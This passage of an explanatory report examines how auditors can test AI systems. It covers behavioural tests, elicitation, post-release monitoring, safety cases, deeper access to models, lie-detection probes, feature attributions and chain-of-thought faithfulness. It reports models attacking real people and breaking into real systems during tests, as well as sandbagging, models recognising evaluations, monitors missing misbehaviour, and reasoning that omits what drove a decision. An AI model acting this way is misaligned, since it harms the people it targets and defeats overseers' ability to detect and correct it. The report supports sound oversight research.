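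Part of a record can mislead even when a model has no hidden objective. With many of AISI's additions in place, Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 both usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but only Mythos 5 went on to attack. An auditor who only asked questions could easily have passed both. AISI could tell them apart because it also let them act, so the result is as much a reason to improve behavioural testing as to doubt it.

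Seth and Sankarapu concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for bias, specified kinds of robustness and narrow limits on capability, and that tests can show that a capability is present. They object to using tests as proof that a model has no hidden objectives, doesn't deceive people, won't start to escape human control, or lacks a catastrophic capability. The last claim differs from a narrow capability limit mainly in its stakes and breadth, so the line between them isn't sharp.

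They argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly presume such proof. Their "audit gap" is the difference between the access needed to gather evidence for a rule and the access independent auditors can get. They rank access on five levels, from behavioural tests up to the powers of a state, and give each rule a colour: green if auditors can routinely check its claims, amber if they could do so under special access arrangements, and red if they would need access they don't generally have. Their inventory has 21 entries. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, is partly green because many of its claims concern measurable things such as bias. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is red.

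The coding is much weaker than the logical argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal texts. They say SB-53 explicitly requires a report on how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and prompt reporting of serious incidents. They infer that such a report is meaningful only if the developer can establish the absence of hidden objectives, and they colour the law red because nobody can. But a developer could comply by reporting that it looked for hidden objectives and remains uncertain whether any exist.

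The colours don't follow consistently from the definition either. Seth and Sankarapu list behavioural tests and documents as the evidence for both SB-53 and the European Union's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models, but of the two they colour only the EU rules amber. They also rank documents between behavioural tests and grey-box access, although documents are a different kind of evidence and can't replace either. Their count of laws with a gap is therefore best read as the opinion of two careful critics. These problems don't affect the point about identical records.

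### Stronger and more realistic tests

One reply is to try harder to bring out the behaviour, which is called elicitation and can include better prompts, extra tools, further training and more computing power. Elicitation is especially useful for claims that a model lacks a capability, because a weak attempt can miss one. AISI has found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes which tasks AI agents can solve. If a model still fails after thorough elicitation, that supports a claim such as "the model can't do this with these tools and this much effort".

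A claim that a model lacks a harmful ability is most convincing when the model fails the tests by a wide margin, and it can quickly become outdated. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model has no offensive hacking ability. By May 2026, two models had completed one of its multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish, so their developers could no longer use that argument in general. Testers can also fail to elicit an ability if the model is sandbagging, or performing below its real ability, and AISI has run a separate exercise to compare ways of detecting this.

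Realism matters more for claims about what a model tends to do than for claims about what it can do. AISI's replays started from the record of an actual task, so they avoided some of the clues in an invented scenario. If a model behaves well in many such replays and shows few signs of recognising them, the auditor has fair evidence that the behaviour is uncommon in similar situations. The method stops working when models recognise the simulation, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it did so too often. Realism can also be dangerous. The July test was realistic partly because it used a real internet connection, which is also why real people became targets.

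### Monitoring after release

Monitoring examines real use, so it avoids the problem of unrepresentative tests and gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested. It can also produce far more data. If a monitor checks ten million conversations and finds no failures, the 3/n bound on the failure rate is 3 in ten million, or 6 in ten million if the monitor catches only half of all failures. Such a result could support a claim that a recognisable failure is very rare in current use. But monitoring can't provide this evidence before release, when a regulator may need it, and it is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm.

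Whether monitoring can show that a harmful behaviour is absent depends on how much the monitor misses. In July 2026, after reviewing about 141,000 records of its models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the review had overlooked a set of records from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records, used a model to review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

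This is a much stronger search, but it is hard to say how strong. The scan found all four known incidents, which would be fairly unlikely if it caught less than 47% of such incidents, but it could still miss about half of them. All four also came from tests built by one partner, and other kinds of incident might be harder to spot. Järviniemi and colleagues also report that Anthropic's routine monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

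### Safety cases

A safety case, as AISI uses the term, is a structured argument about why a system is safe in one specific setting, either during training or in use. It combines several kinds of evidence. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can see which parts of the argument depend on behavioural tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. It claims, among other things, that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. As evidence, it cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

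Combining kinds of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two methods each miss a hidden objective 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time. But if both fail in the same cases, such as when the model recognises that it is being tested, the figure stays at 10%. Seth and Sankarapu make a related point about aviation, where safety cases work partly because engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits what aircraft can do. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of advanced AI.

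A safety case can therefore make a hidden objective seem unlikely, but judging how unlikely is partly subjective. It can give firmer support to the claim that serious harm won't follow even if the model misbehaves. To support this claim, the developer must show that monitoring, human review and limits on access would stop the harm, and auditors can test each of these safeguards by attacking it. The July incident is a reason not to assume that they would hold. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable model.

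## How much does deeper access improve an audit?

Black-box tests leave gaps that more testing can't always fill, so auditors often ask to see more of the system. Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in 2024. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much some kinds of access helped in three simulated audits.

### The argument for deeper access

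Auditors with black-box access have to guess which inputs will reveal a fault, and Casper and colleagues argue that these guesses tend to miss failures with unusual triggers. They also point out that the auditor sees only the combined effect of the system's parts. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. This matters because someone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filter. An auditee can also make its system respond differently to auditors than to ordinary users.

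White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use that calculation to choose the next input instead of using trial and error. This works very well for images but is harder for text, because a word can't change by a small amount. In 2024, some of the best methods for getting round a chatbot's safeguards still relied on people writing the prompts.

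Auditors with this access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Developers train models not to reveal dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge often remains, and fine-tuning on a few examples can make the model reveal it. The result indicates what a thief, or a customer allowed to fine-tune the model, could get out of it.

Casper and colleagues think that activations could even help to support a claim that a model lacks some behavior. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. Black-box tests can only provide examples in which it doesn't. But if no classifier could predict a user's politics from the activations, the model would have little to base a difference on. That would be strong evidence, but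 auditors will probably seldom get it, because a capable model that has just read a statement of someone's politics will almost certainly have some trace of it in its activations, whether or not the trace affects its answers.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors trace faults to their source and decide what to test. Researchers searching widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. A company's test results let auditors concentrate on what the company hasn't tested. Its code can save them weeks of experiments to find the right settings for fine-tuning a large model.

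Cen and Alur describe a fault that an auditor might have spotted in the training objective. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. An outsider who saw the weights could have questioned them immediately, as with the health algorithm's cost label.

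These examples show that deeper access allows more kinds of test, but not how much it improves audits. Black-box auditors can also get some of the benefits. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by working on open models, where they had the weights.

### Why a report should state its access

Two reports might both state that a chatbot gave no useful help with chemical weapons. One team might have sent 3,000 prompts with the filters on, while the other turned the filters off and fine-tuned the model. The second team's finding supports a much stronger conclusion, but readers can't tell the two apart unless the reports describe what access each team had.

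Casper and colleagues worry that weak audits will falsely reassure regulators and the public, and that black-box access will become the norm. They note that in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. This claim is more plausible for source code than for a model's weights, and Sandvig and colleagues also doubted that outsiders could interpret source code. Casper and colleagues add that deep access doesn't make an audit rigorous by itself, since the auditor may still have poor incentives.

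Reports on advanced models seldom give this information, as the low audit-card scores for access showed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators who work inside AI companies to disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation.

### Three simulated audits

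Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe they trained to carry out the audit. They varied the probe's access to the model, its number of queries, and its number of parameters (adjustable weights), which represented the auditor's computing capacity. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's final output. Higher levels added the model's raw score or word probabilities, then its hidden layers (those between input and output) one at a time, starting nearest the output. The team ran every combination 64 times, with different random data and starting points.

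| Audit task | Audited models | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect falsified responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

They scored the first task by the average error of the estimate, and the other two by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. If the probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

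A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and flags 10% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only one flag in 12 is correct. Lies were much more common in these experiments, making up roughly half of the language models' replies.

### Fairness gaps need more queries

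The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of members who received a positive classification. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, and the main difficulty is having too few of them. An auditor who makes 100 queries, 50 per group, and simply compares the two rates has a 95% confidence interval of up to about 20 points either way. Seeing the activations behind those 100 answers doesn't make the sample larger. It can help slightly, because the activations show whether a decision was clear or borderline, which gives some idea of how the classifier would treat similar people.

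Larger probes also cut the error, by 0.02 to 0.10. That may reflect the experiment's design more than the needs of real auditors, since comparing two averages takes almost no computing power. Each probe had to take in all the queries at once, and with 100 queries the smallest probes had layers only one unit wide.

### Falsified responses need a look inside

In the second task, the probe had to identify which reported responses were genuine. Half were, and the other half were the classifier's responses to a different input, which the researchers had chosen so that the answer was wrong but plausible.

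With access to only the final yes or no, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Across all query numbers and probe sizes, the average AUROC rose by 0.08 with the raw score, then adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. The final average was only about 0.69, but this includes probes trained with a single query per model, which did little better than chance at any level of access. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

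A bare "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it, so an auditor would already have to know how the classifier treats that input to recognise the answer as false. Hidden layers contain traces of what the classifier actually processed. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and has lost the least information about it.

The auditor in the experiment did not have the model's weights. An auditor with a trustworthy copy of the model could run the same query and compare the answers, without a probe. Control over running the model may therefore be the more useful form of access for this task.

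### Lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used recorded conversations with four open models: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive the user. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the user's message and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

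Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average AUROC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts averaged 0.92. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, only the text and a summary of its word probabilities, averaged 0.90. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the average was 0.98.

The first comparison is closer than the averages suggest. The table gives the results for the largest probes.

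| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | 0.884 |

Without Qwen, the averages would be 0.905 and 0.910, so the extra transcripts would help slightly more. An auditor might reasonably ask for more data after studying only Mistral, but would ask for a hidden layer after studying only Qwen.

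The large improvement from a single layer is unsurprising. When a language model writes its reply, its activations reflect everything it has read, including the instruction to deceive, while the text of the reply contains only indirect signs of that instruction. A probe may therefore learn to detect the instruction instead of the lying itself.

To see whether the probes had learned something more general, the researchers tested them on other kinds of lie without retraining them. In one, the model denied knowing something it knew after a user announced a harmful purpose. In another, it deliberately picked the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question under similar pressure. In a third, it described its character as the opposite of what it usually claimed. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones.

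The probes did best on the false self-descriptions, scoring about 0.8 for both models tested. Those conversations could include an instruction to lie, which fits the explanation above. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. They had done better with only the text and word probabilities, at 0.57 and 0.56. Training on more transcripts also tended to make probes with hidden layers worse at recognising new kinds of lie, probably because the probes fitted the original kind too closely.

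This is a serious limitation for an auditor. If a probe that scores 0.99 in development finds no lies in a company's chatbot, the auditor has good evidence about lies like those in the training set but only weak evidence about other kinds. Getting better evidence would require examples of those other kinds, and perhaps nobody has them.

### How far the results carry over

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and 56 hidden units, and the researchers trained them on artificial data. A hiring or credit model may have hundreds of inputs related in complicated ways. The language models were larger, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but they were older open models, well behind those companies now release. They were also mostly lying because they had been told to. A model that lied without being told to might leave different traces.

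The scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because a better method might score higher. For example, the researchers compressed each hidden layer of a language model to 256 numbers to keep the probes small. When a simple statistical model used Mistral's nearest layer without compression, its AUROC rose from 0.971 to 0.994. Some of the apparent need for access to Mistral's deeper layers may therefore have come from the compression.

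The experiments also test only some of the access that Casper and colleagues recommend. The simulated auditors could read activations, but they couldn't fine-tune the model, use its weights to search for failures, examine its training data or interview its developers. The results give reason to doubt that more access always helps, but they don't refute the case for white-box and outside-the-box audits.

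Auditors may be able to substitute one resource for another. If a lender refuses to open its model, an auditor measuring approval rates can ask for more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules should specify access, data and computing capacity together for each purpose. Cen and Alur propose starting from a statistical test. The parties first agree on what the auditor will presume, such as that the lender complies with the law, and how much risk of a wrong conclusion they will accept. The auditor can then work out what evidence the test needs, and so what access to request. The presumption can decide the outcome when evidence is scarce, because a lender presumed compliant will tend to pass a weak audit and one that must prove compliance will tend to fail it.

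### What companies risk

Companies usually object to deeper access on the grounds of trade secrets, privacy and security. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable secret, since it is close to a recipe for the product. Training data and logs can contain personal information. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

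Some of these objections have a legal basis. The risk-assessment rules in California's privacy act don't require a business to reveal trade secrets, and European data protection law requires measures to be necessary and proportionate.

Even limited access carries some risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that an evaluator can use a model's output probabilities to work out details of its size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another. But Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. They also suspect that one motive for refusing access is fear that auditors might find something embarrassing or legally damaging.

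### Giving access without giving the model away

Several arrangements let an auditor examine a model without taking a copy of it.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | The auditor runs analyses on the company's servers, which return only the results | Some results could help to reconstruct the model |
| Stand-in model | The auditor develops tests on a mock model, then submits them to run on the real one | The auditor may have to trust the company to run them properly |
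| Secure enclave | A sealed-off part of a computer runs the test, so neither side sees the other's material | Everyone involved has to be online at the same time |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company proves mathematically that a result came from a particular model, without revealing the model | The calculations are very demanding for large models |
| On-site work | The auditor uses the company's machines at its offices | The auditor may come across unrelated secrets |

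On-site work has the longest record in other industries, where nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and food inspectors do it. For AI, it lets auditors see how a company uses and monitors its models internally, which they can't learn from a copy of the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before release. Apollo's business is testing models and it is preparing to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

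Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, accept that on-site evaluators may see more secrets than remote ones. They suggest vetting and supervising the evaluators, limiting what they take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Under their proposal, the company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would then state whether the removals affect the conclusions. Leading AI companies promised such "employee-like" access in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources.

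Another approach, which Charnock and colleagues propose in their January paper, is to match access to risk, with three levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. The first, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. The second adds some internal information and is meant for a significant jump in capability. The third, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for the largest jumps or when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They treat time separately, since an evaluator with full access but less than a week to use it may learn little.

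Such levels would give companies and auditors a common vocabulary and save them from negotiating every detail each time. But someone has to judge how capable a model is before choosing the level, and the evaluation is partly meant to determine that. A developer that underestimates its model may give the auditor too little access to discover the mistake.

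## Can an auditor trust explanations of why a system decided as it did?

An auditor who has measured a system's behaviour may still want to know why it made a particular decision, and so may the person affected. Software can attach an explanation to almost any decision. If a model works from a list of features, such as income and debt, software can calculate how much each one contributed. A language model can write out its reasoning in prose. Either explanation may sound plausible and still misdescribe how the model works.

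### Scoring each feature's contribution

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, includes a typical example. A credit model gave an applicant a score of 0.32 for "good credit", compared with an average of 0.7, and declined the loan. SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, divided the difference of −0.38 among the applicant's features.

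Suppose the model used only income and debt. SHAP starts from the model's average output and fills in the applicant's real values one at a time, averaging over other people's values for any input not yet filled in.

| Values put in so far | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Income | 0.60 |
| Debt | 0.50 |
| Income and debt | 0.32 |

Adding income lowers the output by 0.10 if it goes in first and by 0.18 if it goes in after debt. SHAP averages the two orders, so income scores −0.14. Debt, scored the same way, gets −0.24. With ten features there are more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists the computation required among SHAP's main limitations.

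Integrated Gradients, another common method, needs a model whose output changes smoothly, such as a neural network. It starts from a baseline input b, often all zeros, and moves every feature towards its real value at once, along a straight line to the input x. Feature j's score is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × the average slope of the output with respect to feature j along that line.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as the continuous counterpart of SHAP's step-by-step approach.

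Both methods have a property called completeness, meaning the scores add up to the model's output minus the baseline output. In the example, −0.14 and −0.24 add up to −0.38. This appeals to auditors because the scores account for the whole difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for the average one.

### One score, opposite behaviour

Completeness doesn't determine how the output would change if the applicant's circumstances changed. Suppose three models each have a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant at x = 1.

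| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score for x | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(x) = 4x − 3x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| h(x) = x − x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so x scores 1 under both f and g. But raising x from 1 raises f and lowers g, because g peaks at x = 2/3 and is falling at x = 1. An applicant who learned that x had counted in her favour might try to increase it, which would hurt her chances under g. Under h, the score of 0 suggests that the model ignores x, although its output is sensitive to x at x = 1.

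*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero SHAP values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result.

They also proved that the problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. The theorem concerns an auditor who knows a feature's score for one input and wants to decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get alone.

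The theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the auditor cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple bends elsewhere, which is true of moderately large neural networks. Under these conditions, whatever rule the auditor uses to interpret the scores,

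guaranteed rate of correct "yes" answers + guaranteed rate of correct "no" answers ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the auditor can't be sure of doing better than guessing. The proof generalises the example of f and g by showing that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both.

This is a worst-case result, and explanations may be more reliable for the models companies actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They then used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that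 use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its slope there, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The networks were small, so the results are only suggestive for larger models, but they do suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful to the individual model and stable across models like these. Even if SHAP calculates its scores correctly for each model, an applicant could get a different reason after a routine retraining. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*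 (2025) treats such shifts as a compliance risk for lenders, who are supposed to give clear and consistent reasons.

### Better ways to find out what would change a decision

Attribution works for models that are linear or nearly so. If the output is a weighted sum of the features, each feature's score is its weight times its difference from the baseline. An auditor can divide the score by that difference to get the weight, which shows how much any change in the feature would change the output. The sign of the score alone can still mislead. For example, in a model where higher income raises the output, a low income gets a negative score because it is below the baseline.

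For other models, it is usually better to change the feature and run the model again. This is the paired-input method from correspondence studies, and it needs only black-box access. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries this would take in one case. They assumed that the model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and asked whether changing a feature by up to 5% could shift the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect such a feature more than 90% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. If ten features can change together, the test needs about 20,000 queries. That is manageable with unrestricted access to the model, but not for an auditor who has to submit invented loan applications through a website.

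Some explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a particular feature and who receives a decision and an explanation for each query.

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 2 × income − debt is above zero. An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.8 scores −0.2 and is refused. The nearest point at which the decision changes is income 0.38 and debt 0.76, with age unchanged. For a linear classifier, the shortest route to a different decision always runs in the direction of the weights, so the auditor can conclude from this one query that the model gives age no weight. An auditor without explanations could compare random pairs of applicants who differ only in age. If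 age changed the decision in 1% of pairs, the auditor would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

Other explanations help less. An "anchor" describes a region around the input in which the decision stays the same. Yadav and colleagues showed that anchors may give the auditor no advantage in the worst case, but they greatly reduced the number of queries in experiments on standard datasets. For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no questions that led to the decision, and the auditor may need about as many queries as the tree has branching points.

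The single-query result depends on two strong assumptions, that the auditor knows the model is linear and that the company answers truthfully. In a neural network, the nearest counterfactual might change age for one applicant but not for another, so an auditor would need many counterfactuals to estimate how widely the model uses age.

A company can also avoid the problem by using an inherently interpretable model, such as a scorecard with a dozen weights or a short decision tree, that is simple enough for people to read how it works. A scorecard needs no separate explanation method, because its weights show how an applicant's score would change if their debt fell. Whether such a model performs as well as an opaque one depends on the task, and an auditor can ask the company to train a simple model on the same data and compare the results. If the simple model is equally accurate, it is hard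 to see what the company gains from the opaque one. Even a readable model needs testing for bias, since age and housing status could combine into a proxy for ethnicity.

In their survey of the research, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report that companies can make an unfair model's explanations look fair.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

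A language model's chain of thought often reads like a full account of its decision. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions that influence.

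In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time when it was a user's suggestion, but only 35.5% when it appeared to be their own earlier answer.

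These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A simple keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they have recognised. That may be right, but final answers are also shorter, and a keyword can appear in the reasoning without any acknowledgement that the hint influenced the model. Either way, an auditor who sees only the final answer will miss most acknowledgements.

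In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tried to get models to disclose more. He tested 11 models in December 2025, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. This rate isn't comparable with Young's, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it. When the models were told that their reasoning was being monitored, the rate was 21.8%, which is not clearly different.

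When Mehta told the models to look for hints and report them, they did so every time in the main experiment. But his program also recorded a report in 68.2% of 220 control trials without a hint. Some of these may not be real false alarms, because the program searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a reply like "I notice no hints". The instruction also made the models less accurate and more likely to follow the hints they found. An auditor therefore can't solve the problem just by asking for full disclosure.

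### Reasons missing from loan and hiring decisions

Hints in exam questions are rather artificial. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to an audit, in which seven language models decided on job interviews, loans and university admissions.

The researchers had another language model read 30 of the applications for each task and suggest factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, software wrote two versions of every application tested, one with the factor strengthened and the other with it weakened or removed. The researchers looked for factors that changed decisions more often in one direction than chance would explain, correcting for the number of factors tested. They then checked the reasoning in cases where the decision had flipped, and counted the factor as an "unverbalized bias" if it was cited as a justification in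 no more than 30% of them. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

In hiring, they found such effects in favour of women in five of the seven models, and in favour of Black-sounding names in five. These typically shifted interview rates by three to five percentage points. In loan decisions, some models favoured applicants who wrote more formally or seemed more proficient in English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

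To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias, either secretly or openly. The method caught 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. But it can test only factors that have been suggested, and changing one factor can accidentally change others. An automatic check for such side effects removed 42% of the suggested factors but may have missed some faulty ones. The result also depends on the chosen 30% threshold. A model that cites religion in 40% of flipped decisions would pass, although most of its explanations for those decisions would leave religion out.

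### What stated reasoning is still good for

An explanation that leaves out a hint may still be accurate in the rest of its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since no short text can describe everything a large network computes. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test counted as faithful on other tests. Models also mentioned hints more often when given more room to reason, at rates of up to 90% in some settings. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the written steps matter. It altered the activations for individual steps and found that the answer followed from the steps more reliably in the more capable of two models.

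This is a good defence of the reasoning as a partial record, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether race influenced a decision. If it did, an explanation that omits race is as misleading as a false one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do next, although they used other language models in place of people. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two respects. One of 18 models judged the first patient and explained its answer, and five other models predicted how it would judge the second, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

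(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contain useful information. Most of the benefit, however, didn't depend on the model explaining itself. Substituting an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer reduced the gain by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The models' own explanations therefore seem to contain only a little more information about how they decide than another model's explanations do.

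The averages also hide the roughly 5% to 15% of explanations that led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, citing a principle against taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it steered into the men.

Stated reasoning is most useful to an auditor when it contains something incriminating. If a hiring model writes that it marked an applicant down for being pregnant, the auditor has a strong lead and can test it by changing that detail and running the application again. The reasoning can also suggest factors that nobody had thought to test. OpenAI has found that leading models have little ability to control their chains of thought when told, for instance, to avoid certain words. This makes deliberate concealment harder, but a model may still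 omit a factor without trying to hide it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They would keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but want anyone who presents one as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the result. An auditor should also record whether they saw the full reasoning, because some companies show outsiders only a summary.

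### What the law asks for

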